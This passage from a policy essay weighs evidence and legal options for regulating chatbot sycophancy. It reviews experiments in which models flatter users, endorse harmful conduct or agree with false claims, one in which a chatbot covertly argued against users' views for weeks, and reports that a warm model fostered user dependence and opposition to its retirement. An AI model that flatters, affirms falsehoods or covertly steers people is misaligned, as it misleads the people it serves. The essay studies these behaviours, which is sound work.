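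Dependence was clearly part of the demand for GPT-4o, though. Fortune (2026) reported that users' complaints about GPT-5.2 stemmed partly from guardrails OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and discourage the relationships people had formed with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. If so, the product helped create the preference that its defenders want to respect. Posts alone can't show how often this happened, because people who like GPT-4o and people who can't cope without it may both ask for it back.

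The posts also don't represent ordinary users. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune. This figure somewhat understates the model's appeal, because people without a subscription couldn't choose it.

### Does choice discipline companies?

User choice works well against flattery that people notice and dislike. Noshin and colleagues describe users who tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, compared its answers with those of Claude or Gemini, and sometimes stopped using it. One switched to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude.

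But these users noticed the flattery largely because they already knew the right answer, which people who ask for advice usually don't. Another user believed in a project because ChatGPT kept praising it, then lost all motivation to continue after learning that the praise was indiscriminate. Switching to a competitor at that point doesn't recover the lost time.

Competition for users may also reward bad advice. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* that found users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. Ambrose treats this as a reason to leave such models alone, but it supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Georgetown Law (2025) also doubts that companies will voluntarily adopt measures against sycophancy when those measures conflict with how they make money.

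OpenAI's experience in 2025 fits both views, because market pressure worked first against a flattering personality and then in favor of one. In April, public ridicule made the company withdraw an update that flattered users too much. In August, paying customers made it bring back a model that The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for its people-pleasing style.

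Later events are more encouraging for opponents of regulation. OpenAI kept a less validating model as its default and eventually retired GPT-4o, and there is no sign that it lost a large share of its users as a result. The competition argument for binding rules assumes that companies lose customers when their chatbots are candid, but here the loss seems to have been small. However, OpenAI used complaints about lost warmth to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so users may have stayed because the company restored some of it.

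### Who holds a company to its own guidelines?

OpenAI mostly decides how its models behave, since it writes the Model Spec, trains its models to follow it and chooses when to change it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a public reference point that people can use to critique the company. With the October 2026 revision, OpenAI also invited people to say where the balance was wrong, but critics can't make the company act on what they say.

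Reputation does put some pressure on developers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and journalists can embarrass a developer more easily when they can quote its own words. Outsiders can also test some of the commitments. To check whether a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, a researcher could pose first as an enthusiastic supporter of a policy and then as an opponent, ask the same question each time, and compare the substance of the replies.

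This works only where guidelines are specific. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't show the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. A company can satisfy guidelines like that even if its chatbot behaves badly in the conversations that matter. It can also drop inconvenient commitments from the next edition.

### Can existing law punish false claims about personality?

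A state doesn't need a personality standard to sue a company that lies about its chatbot, because deception law already protects consumers of any age. Ambrose notes that Pennsylvania announced a lawsuit in May 2026 against the companion chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots was falsely labelled a licensed mental health professional.

A licence is an easy case because a person either has one or doesn't. Most claims about personality are vaguer. An advertisement that calls a chatbot thoughtful is too vague for a court to find false, but a promise that the chatbot corrects users' mistakes at least 90% of the time would be simple to test. The Model Spec is somewhere between the two in precision, but it would be a weak basis for a lawsuit because OpenAI says openly that its models do not yet fully reflect it.

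A state may do better to challenge the names of personality settings. Ambrose quotes ChatGPT's "candid" option as offering "no-nonsense, plain-spoken input". If tests showed that this option endorsed flawed business plans as often as the default, a state could argue that the name misled people who chose it to get honest advice. OpenAI would reply that the description concerns tone. A court could reasonably side with either, but it would at least be weighing evidence about what the chatbot does.

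A larger gap in deception law is that it punishes false statements but not silence. A company that says nothing about how often its chatbot flatters people has made no claim to disprove, and a few successful lawsuits over false claims might lead other companies to say less too. Opponents of standardization who want to rely on existing law therefore have a reason to accept one modest new rule requiring companies to publish specific, testable statements about how their chatbots behave by default.

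## How much harm does a sycophantic default do?

Requiring developers to publish test results places only a small burden on them, so even fairly weak evidence of harm would justify it. A ban with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation needs much stronger evidence. Several recent experiments have measured how agreeable chatbots affect people, and their results conflict. In one, a single flattering conversation made people less willing to apologize. In another, a mildly sycophantic chatbot made people's decisions more moderate. The main experiments recruited American adults, so they provide little evidence about the minors whom most of the new laws protect.

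### What one flattering conversation does

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first tested 11 commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among the replies that clearly took a side, they counted those that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

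The models endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did, a figure that covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts (Stanford University, 2026). The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points. In a chart reproduced by The Decoder, people endorsed the user in 39% of advice requests and the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher, so the average model endorsed the user in about 87% of those requests. Models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed the harmful acts in 47% of cases.

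These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The human answers used for comparison may also be harsh. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that these answers came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of a Reddit post and read one reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

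Flattery had its largest effects on the imagined conflicts. Participants who read an endorsement rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and were 1 to 1.5 points less willing to make repairs. With real conflicts, they rated themselves 1 point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make repairs. That half-point gap is a 10% drop in willingness, and it is the best single estimate of flattery's effect in an actual conversation. In messages to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

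For the live conversations, the researchers built a chatbot to flatter instead of using an ordinary default, but they checked that it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the defaults of 2025.

The comparison group is a bigger problem. Its chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, and no group talked to a neutral chatbot or went without one. If people would have rated their willingness to apologize at 4 without any advice, a half-point gap could mean that flattery lowered the rating to 3.5, or that criticism raised it to 4.5. The researchers did try neutral replies, but participants often took these as approval. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows how many apologized.

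Cheng and colleagues also tested two measures that regulators might hope would help. Writing replies in a neutral, machine-like style instead of a warm, human-like one made no significant difference to participants' judgments of the conflict. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but flattery affected them just as much. According to Fortune, Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said that sycophantic replies affect even users who recognize them as sycophantic.

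### Ordinary decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included people who decided without any chatbot, a group that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund, and how much tax a fictional person owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to one set up to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

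The ChatGPT-like chatbot was measurably sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 tasks. If people took this at face value, those leaning toward a high number should have gone higher and those leaning toward a low number lower. The researchers tested for that with an equation:

Choice = α + β₀·Up + β₁·Chat·Up + β₂·Chat·Down + ε

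Talking to the chatbot brought the two groups closer together. Among people leaning up, those who talked to it chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than those who didn't. Among people leaning down, they chose 0.103 higher. The gap between the groups was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and the conversation reduced it by 0.216, or roughly a fifth.

Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. The likely explanation for the result is that even a flattering adviser provides information. More than a third of the considerations the chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, and it made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

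The chatbot with extra flattery produced no such moderation, and the gap was about the same as among people who had no chatbot. The extra sycophancy therefore harmed users by depriving them of a second opinion, but it didn't make them more extreme than they would have been alone.

These results are reassuring about small decisions. The conversations lasted no more than four minutes, most of the stakes were a few dollars, and few people's self-respect depends on how they divide a budget between two goods. When a question has no correct answer, moving toward the middle is not always an improvement. The researchers measured each choice straight after the conversation, so they could not tell whether people would have stood by it a week later.

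#### Are chatbots becoming more sycophantic?

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. But about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ChatGPT-like chatbot in the experiment, and the researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

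This counts against one version of the competition argument for binding rules, in which rivals flatter more and more to win users. Participants liked the extra-flattering chatbot slightly less and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The evidence is consistent with a milder version, in which companies have already settled on the amount of flattery users like best and competition keeps them there. No company in the sample offered a chatbot that argued both sides equally. The comparison also used the researchers' own system prompt and messages about economic choices, so a consumer app could respond differently to someone asking about a divorce.

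### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 American adults, of what happens when people keep returning to a flattering chatbot. All five used GPT-4o, which the researchers either instructed to support the user's views or made neutral by removing validating language in a second step. An ordinary default would fall between these two versions, so the experiments probably overstate the difference a regulator could make by reducing a typical chatbot's flattery.

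In one study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot and then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had talked to the flattering version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

The longest study assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about subjects the researchers chose because uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. At that difference, a randomly chosen person from the flattered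 group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

The flattered group also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people, felt no less understood by them, and didn't become less intellectually humble. Their mood didn't differ from that of the other groups. The researchers had registered social satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure, so that finding should be repeated before a legislature relies on it. The study ended after three weeks, so we don't know whether the effect would grow, level off or fade once people stopped using the chatbot.

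Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, helps explain the conflict between the earlier results. People who had one flattering conversation about a conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different things, but part of the gap they found probably arose because the critical chatbot made people more contrite.

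How much agreement users want seems to depend on the subject. They may want much more of it about a quarrel with their sister than about a lottery ticket. When 500 people discussed a personal problem with flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but didn't disproportionately say it gave the most useful advice.

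### Does a warm manner make a chatbot less accurate?

Style made no difference to Cheng and colleagues' participants because the researchers held the content of the advice constant. A developer who trains a model to sound warmer may also change the content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this happens in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They told GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

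The warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the original models, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. A warm model is most likely to agree with a user who does both, such as someone who says they feel low and think the Earth is flat. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could miss the problem.

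To check that warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models stayed about as accurate as the originals, and some improved.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth caused the decline. They trained models on a larger set of similar conversations without changing the tone, and performance fell about as much as it did after training on warm replies, or more. On a set of school mathematics problems, one version of Meta's Llama fell from 39% to 25% correct after the neutral training but scored 41% after the warm training. Shi and colleagues conclude that retraining on casual conversation damaged the models, whatever its tone.

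Both groups may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran the cold comparison only on their three larger models, while at least two of the three models that Shi and colleagues retrained were small. Small models lose other abilities more easily when developers retrain them. Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that constant warmth has a drawback. When they trained the models to be warm in every reply, using material better matched to the tests, all three did worse on a test of honesty under pressure. The models did better on that test when their tone varied by subject, such as firm for mistaken beliefs and warm for emotional support.

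So warmth can make a model less accurate, but it doesn't have to. None of the models tested were ones that companies offer, and OpenAI or Anthropic can train a model more carefully than a research group rewriting a few thousand replies. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how large the problem is in deployed systems. A developer that makes its default warmer should therefore retest its accuracy, particularly with users who are upset, but these findings don't justify a rule against warmth.

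### From the experiment to everyday use

Experiments usually assign people to have the conversation researchers want to study, but that conversation may seldom happen in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this matters. They built a chatbot with web search and voice input, and had 3,160 registered voters use it for their own purposes. After a month, the chatbot began covertly arguing against one group's views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.

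Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. The covert chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to persuade, because basic income never came up with 40% of its users, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to the home page.

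This chatbot opposed its users instead of flattering them, so the result doesn't measure sycophancy, but it does suggest caution about multiplying Cheng and colleagues' half-point effect by the number of people who use ChatGPT. Most conversations aren't about whether to apologize. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots but only 14% used them for companionship or emotional support. Still, flattery can come up in more kinds of conversation than political argument can, since a chatbot can overpraise a spreadsheet as easily as a personal decision.

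Some evidence also suggests that strengthening a view is harder than weakening one. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed a chatbot either to reinforce or to undermine people's political opinions. Undermining made people less confident for up to 21 days, while reinforcement had no detectable effect. Conlon and Schwardmann cite another study, on four polarized political issues, in which standard models didn't change attitudes but some explicitly sycophantic ones did. A default that agrees with everyone's politics is therefore not an obvious danger to most adults, though people's opinions on immigration policy may be more settled than their opinions about a recent personal argument.

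### How many people keep the default?

A chatbot's default personality matters mainly because most users don't choose their own. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the British public, 74.8% of people who used chatbots at least weekly said they do not change the tone settings. If that share held worldwide, about 750 million of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users would be getting the tone OpenAI picked.

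Defaults also have strong effects in other products. Workers are far more likely to save in a pension plan that enrols them automatically than in one they have to join. But workers can go decades without noticing a pension default, whereas people see a chatbot's manner in every reply and can change it by typing "be blunt", without opening a settings menu. The survey question covered only settings, so it may understate how many people adjust the tone. Some people may also keep the default because they like it.

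A legal default of candour would therefore reach many people, but not all of them would keep it. The 54.6% who preferred the flattering chatbot for personal problems had just tried the alternatives, and some of them would presumably ask for more support if a new default offered less. A candid default would most help people who have no strong preference, which is still a reasonable aim for a policy.

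### Lawsuits and rare disasters

Small average effects don't rule out severe harm to a few people. If researchers had watched all 1,510 of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants for a mental health crisis caused by the chatbot and seen none, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as about one in 500. A rate of one in 100,000 would be too low for any experiment described so far to detect, but among a billion users it would mean 10,000 people.

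Legislators have relied on lawsuits and news reports for evidence of this kind of harm. JCOTS counts five wrongful death suits against OpenAI by November 2025 and more than 50 psychological crises that the *New York Times* had linked to chatbots. It finds that both adults and minors have been harmed, and that general-purpose chatbots pose the same kinds of risk as those sold as companions.

A lawsuit can establish a lot about one death because lawyers can obtain the full conversation and the company's internal messages. A court can then decide whether the chatbot encouraged the person and whether the company had been warned. Records of a chatbot agreeing for months that a user's family was against them would be strong evidence that such a thing can happen and that someone could have prevented it.

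Lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. These cases drew public attention because people had died, and nobody has counted similar conversations that ended well. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average, a population of one billion would have about 100,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would have used a chatbot shortly before they died. Five lawsuits are compatible with chatbots causing very few deaths, or many that no family has traced to a chatbot. Chatbots may also have prevented some deaths, which would never lead to a lawsuit.

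Like Florida's complaint, the suits concern more than flattery. Reducing sycophancy might have helped in some of these cases, but a crisis protocol would address the danger of suicide more directly.

JCOTS concludes that there is "little scientific evidence" for population-wide causal links between chatbot design and emotional harm. It attributes this to the technology being new and to the many other influences on people's lives. It still recommends legislation, because the worst outcomes are serious, companies have not shown enough commitment to preventing them voluntarily, and researchers can't get the evidence without better access. It also points out that lawmakers who wanted conclusive research on social media before acting waited a long time. This is a good argument for rules that produce information and for precautions against suicide. It is a weaker argument for regulating everyday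 praise, where another year's delay would do most users little harm.

### Which rules the evidence could justify

For adults, the evidence is strong enough to support a duty to test general-purpose chatbots for sycophancy and publish the results. Every model in the largest comparison favoured the user's side, and extra flattery made the advice less valuable. The tests should concentrate on personal advice and on users in distress, where the clearest problems appeared. A duty to take steps to reduce sycophancy in those conversations is also defensible, since users would lose some pleasant agreement but might avoid some bad decisions. The case for this second duty is moderate, because the measured effects are mostly small and researchers have not shown that any of them lasts.

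A label is harder to assess. If flattery works even on people who recognize it, an on-screen warning may do little during a conversation. A published score could still help people choose a chatbot beforehand. Researchers have not yet tested either.

The evidence falls well short of justifying an output rule that punishes individual flattering replies. In the only experiment here that compared a chatbot resembling an ordinary default with no chatbot at all, the sycophantic advice did slightly more good than harm. The evidence for a persona mandate is weaker still, because people were just as susceptible to being told they were right when the chatbot had a machine-like style. These experiments don't support restricting flattery toward children either, though legislators may have other reasons to do so.

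A long trial with real products could change these conclusions. A company would randomly assign consenting adults to either its current default or a less sycophantic version of the same model for a year, then follow them for some months afterward. Researchers would ask participants about decisions such as leaving a job, lending money or ending a relationship, and where possible ask the other people involved. To reliably detect an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, the trial would need about 6,300 people per group. To detect a doubling in the rate of a crisis that normally affects one person in 10,000, it would need about 235,000 per group.

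No university could recruit that many people, but OpenAI could run the trial on a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. It already runs shorter trials to see which version people come back to. If the less sycophantic version led to fewer regretted decisions or fewer crises, a binding minimum for adults would be much easier to defend. If a trial that large found no difference, there would be little reason to require more than disclosure.

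## Can sycophancy be specified well enough to enforce?

A binding minimum for adults would need a definition of sycophancy that a laboratory can test and a court can apply. Researchers can fairly easily define and measure some kinds of sycophancy, such as giving up a correct answer because the user objects or praising work that has an obvious and serious flaw. Defining when encouragement becomes flattery is much harder, and New York's law bans flattery without defining it.

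### What researchers count as sycophancy

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours. They sorted these behaviours into eight kinds, based on what the chatbot favours and whether it does so openly or indirectly. The table gives an example of each kind and the number of papers that covered it. Some papers covered several.

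| What the chatbot favours | Openly | Indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim | Agrees that a wrong date is right (44 papers) | Answers a question without correcting its false premise (11) |
| An opinion | Takes the user's side in a quarrel (30) | Mentions only the arguments for the user's view (16) |
| The user's abilities | Calls a mediocre poem a masterpiece (12) | Quietly applies a lower standard (1) |
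| The user's feelings | Calls the user's anger justified, whether or not it is (11) | Leaves out criticism that might hurt (5) |

Researchers have mostly studied agreement with factual mistakes. California's law restricts excessive praise, which only 12 of the papers covered.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Of the 106, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about what counts as sycophancy. Each expert rated 24 short descriptions of chatbot behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean that experts always gave the same ratings. The average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.960.

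A standard formula connects the two figures:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of one expert's ratings and R is the reliability of the average of k experts' ratings. By this formula, a panel of three would have a reliability of only about 0.40, and a panel would need 18 experts to reach 0.80, a common benchmark for good reliability. A trial with one expert witness on each side would therefore be a poor way to decide whether a borderline reply was sycophantic. Trained graders who read full conversations and follow detailed instructions would probably agree more often than experts who rated one-line descriptions.

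The experts' average ratings do show where they would support a law. They rated unwarranted praise 1.74, and they gave their highest rating to changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects. Favouring the user's position scored about the same when done openly (1.13) as indirectly (1.20), but favouring the user as a person scored 1.15 when done openly and only 0.14 when done indirectly. Most experts would therefore accept a rule against unwarranted praise as a rule about sycophancy, but not one against a deferential tone.

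This disagreement extends to tests. SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether models give in when users dispute facts, ranks Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it tested. ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice, ranks it the least sycophantic. Both rankings may be correct, since the benchmarks measure different behaviours. If a statute required "a sycophancy test" without naming the behaviour, each company could choose a test that its chatbot passes.

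### Asking ordinary readers

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and objected that researchers were not evaluating how people perceive it. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, did ask people. Their three samples totalled 877 adults, who each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and then rated the chatbot. The researchers began with 30 statements and kept eight, which fell into three groups:

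- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question the user's assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to take part.

The statements measured their groups fairly well, with loadings (how strongly each statement is tied to its group) from 0.57 to 0.93 in the second and third samples. But the correlations between the groups were only 0.27 to 0.62, so two chatbots could get the same total score for different reasons. Readers also tended to see excitement as good and obsequiousness as bad.

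The scale reliably distinguished chatbots told to flatter users from those told to challenge them. It also worked when language models did the rating, which would make large-scale testing affordable. A regulator would have the harder task of distinguishing a slightly too agreeable chatbot from an acceptable one.

The scale also doesn't measure whether the chatbot was right to agree. A chatbot that enthusiastically agrees with a user that smoking causes cancer gets a high score for sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues found that people who saw a chatbot as sycophantic also tended to see it as empathetic. A legal limit on the score would therefore give companies a reason to make their chatbots colder. The scale is useful for research and could form part of a published rating, but it would be a bad basis for a fine.

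### A test with three conditions

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule that does consider whether the chatbot was right to agree. A reply is sycophantic only if it meets all three conditions:

1. The user states or implies a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
2. The reply moves toward it.
3. The move makes the reply less sound, for instance because it leaves a mistake uncorrected, accepts a doubtful premise or sounds too certain.

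Under the third condition, warmth, politeness and sympathy don't count as sycophancy on their own. Changing an answer in response to new evidence doesn't count either. But a reply with no false statements can still be sycophantic if it leaves out something the user needed to know. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that a flatterer can avoid outright falsehood by exaggerating partial truths and playing down faults.

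The first condition makes the rule too narrow for a law about flattery. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and the chatbot begins with "What a brilliant question!", the user has expressed no belief or preference for the chatbot to move toward. Yet Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to avoid this sort of praise. A legal definition would need to cover unprompted praise separately.

### Excessive compared with what?

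California's law restricts "excessive" praise, and many research definitions use a similar word, which needs a baseline. Suppose a panel of teachers gives an essay 6 out of 10. A chatbot gives it 7 when the user says a stranger wrote it and 8 when the user claims to be the author. The chatbot is two marks too generous by the teachers' standard, but only one by the standard it applies to a stranger's work. A rival chatbot that gives the essay 8 in both cases doesn't favour the user, although the user gets the same inflated mark.

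Comparing a chatbot's answers to different versions of a question works well for measuring sycophancy about facts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. This avoids treating ignorance as flattery, but it requires a question with a known answer. For personal advice, ELEPHANT compares the chatbot's answers with human ones, so the result depends on which humans the researchers choose. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot as their baseline and defined sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views. That definition suited their experiment, but a law that copied it would restrict chatbots from agreeing with users who are right.

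Another approach is to ask how far a reasonable listener would change their mind. Suppose a chatbot assigns an 80% probability to a railway having opened in 1863 and 20% to 1868. The user says 1868, and users choose the right one of two such dates 70% of the time. The odds of 1868 start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 0.7/0.3 gives 0.58, a probability of about 37%. The chatbot should therefore become less confident but still answer 1863. If it instead raises the probability of 1868 to 60%, 17 points of the 40-point increase are reasonable and 23 are excessive.

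The calculation is easy once someone has supplied the 70%, but nobody knows the right figure for real users. It would also vary between users. A pharmacist's statement about a drug dose deserves more weight than a child's, and a chatbot usually can't check which it is talking to.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models agree with factual mistakes largely because they take reasonable updating too far. They gave four advanced models multiple-choice questions and added a claim that a wrong answer was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that only a private grader, and not the user, would see the answer made little difference. These results suggest that the models agreed more because they gave the user's claim too much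 weight as evidence than because they were seeking approval.

A regulator doesn't have to determine why this happens, since the user gets a wrong answer either way. But the study shows that a blanket ban on changing an answer after a user objects would be a mistake. The ban should apply only when the user has given no good reason for the change.

### Four replies to one student

The two state laws protect minors, so suppose that a 16-year-old asks a general-purpose chatbot about an essay on the Great Wall of China. The opening is good, the second half has no evidence, and one line wrongly states that the Wall is visible from the Moon. The student says it's the best thing they have ever written. They then ask about the opening, the second half, the essay as a whole and the line about the Moon, and get these replies:

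1. Earned praise: "The opening is clear and gets to the argument quickly."
2. Tactful encouragement: "This half is a promising start. Some evidence would make it much stronger."
3. Unearned praise: "This is a brilliant essay that any journal would publish."
4. Agreement with a false belief: "Yes, you can see the Wall from the Moon, so keep that line."

The table shows how each would probably fare under the text published by the New York State Senate, the enacted California wording reproduced by GovBuddy, and Li and colleagues' test.

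| Reply | New York: "flattery or sycophancy" | California: disproportionate praise or flattery | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned praise | Probably allowed | Allowed | Not sycophantic |
| Tactful encouragement | Probably allowed, but "promising" is open to dispute | Allowed | Not sycophantic, because it identifies the weakness |
| Unearned praise | Prohibited | Covered, but a breach only if the operator failed to take reasonable measures | Sycophantic |
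| Agreement with a false belief | Unclear | Not covered | Sycophantic |

All three agree about the unearned praise. They differ most about the Moon, even though researchers have studied agreement with false claims more than any other kind of sycophancy.

In New York, the answer depends on what "sycophancy" means. Courts often consult a dictionary when a statute leaves a word undefined, and the dictionary entries that Rehani and colleagues collected describe insincere praise of powerful people, usually for personal advantage. Confirming a false fact about the Moon is clearly sycophancy in the sense AI researchers use, but not in the dictionary sense. The dictionary sense also fits chatbots badly, because it is unclear what sincerity would mean for a chatbot. Rehani and colleagues tried to measure perceived sincerity but dropped the statements they used for it because the results were inconsistent.

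California's June draft defined sycophancy in terms of engagement and impaired autonomy. It would have been harder to apply to any of the four replies, because nobody could establish either by reading "This is a brilliant essay". Ye and colleagues criticized similar wording in the bill for defining sycophancy by its consequences without identifying the behaviour that causes them. The enacted wording is better in this respect because a grader can compare the praise with the essay.

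### "I'm proud of you for telling me that"

The Future of Privacy Forum gives an example that is harder to judge, in which a chatbot replies to a child who has confided in it. The reply is kind and may encourage the child to tell an adult too.

In New York, flattery may not be the main legal problem with a chatbot telling a child it is proud of them. The law separately bans replies suggesting that the chatbot experiences human emotions, which include pride. Being proud of someone can also imply a personal relationship, another banned feature. An operator could avoid both problems with "It took courage to say that," but this might still count as flattery. If the child has just disclosed abuse, the statement is probably true, and a sensible attorney general would leave it alone. But the statute has no exception for true or helpful praise.

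Under California's wording, the praise is proportionate if the child disclosed abuse but may be disproportionate if the child admitted to skipping breakfast. The operator would also have to consider the state's separate rule on claims that a chatbot can feel emotion. Li and colleagues' test would normally allow the reply, because sympathy doesn't make it less sound. The test would not allow it if the child had just announced a plan to stop taking insulin and the chatbot expressed pride without warning of the danger.

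The same eight words can therefore be supportive, excessive or dangerous. A regulator would need to read the conversation to judge them and couldn't rely on a list of forbidden phrases.

### What a 90% accurate grader gets wrong

Nobody can read a large service's conversations by hand, so automated graders would have to do most of the work. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 replies are sycophantic. A grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

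- It correctly flags 180 of the 200 sycophantic replies and misses 20.
- It wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable replies.
- It flags 670 replies in total, of which 180, or about 27%, are really sycophantic.

Nearly three out of four replies the grader flagged as sycophantic would be acceptable. Acceptable replies are so much more common than sycophantic ones that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many mistakes.

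The same grader is much better at estimating how often a chatbot is sycophantic. It flagged 6.7% of the replies, and a regulator that knows its error rates can correct for them:

(0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

This gives the true rate of 2%, though the regulator still doesn't know which replies were sycophantic. A rule about a chatbot's overall rate can therefore rely on a much less accurate automated grader than penalties for individual replies would require.

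The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If the grader actually flags 6% of acceptable replies and the regulator assumes 5%, the estimate rises from 2% to about 3.2%. The error rates could also depend on the chatbot's manner. Suppose a grader mistakes warmth for flattery and wrongly flags 8% of a warm chatbot's acceptable replies but only 3% of a dry one's. If both chatbots are truly sycophantic 2% of the time, the grader will flag 9.6% of the warm one's replies and 4.7% of the dry one's. A regulator that used a single correction for both would penalize the warm one for its manner. To avoid this, the regulator would need people to check a sample of each chatbot's replies, with several people checking each borderline reply.

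### One bad reply in 10,000

If a chatbot sends a million replies a day to users covered by a rule against flattery, and one reply in 10,000 breaks the rule, there would be 100 violations a day, or 36,500 a year.

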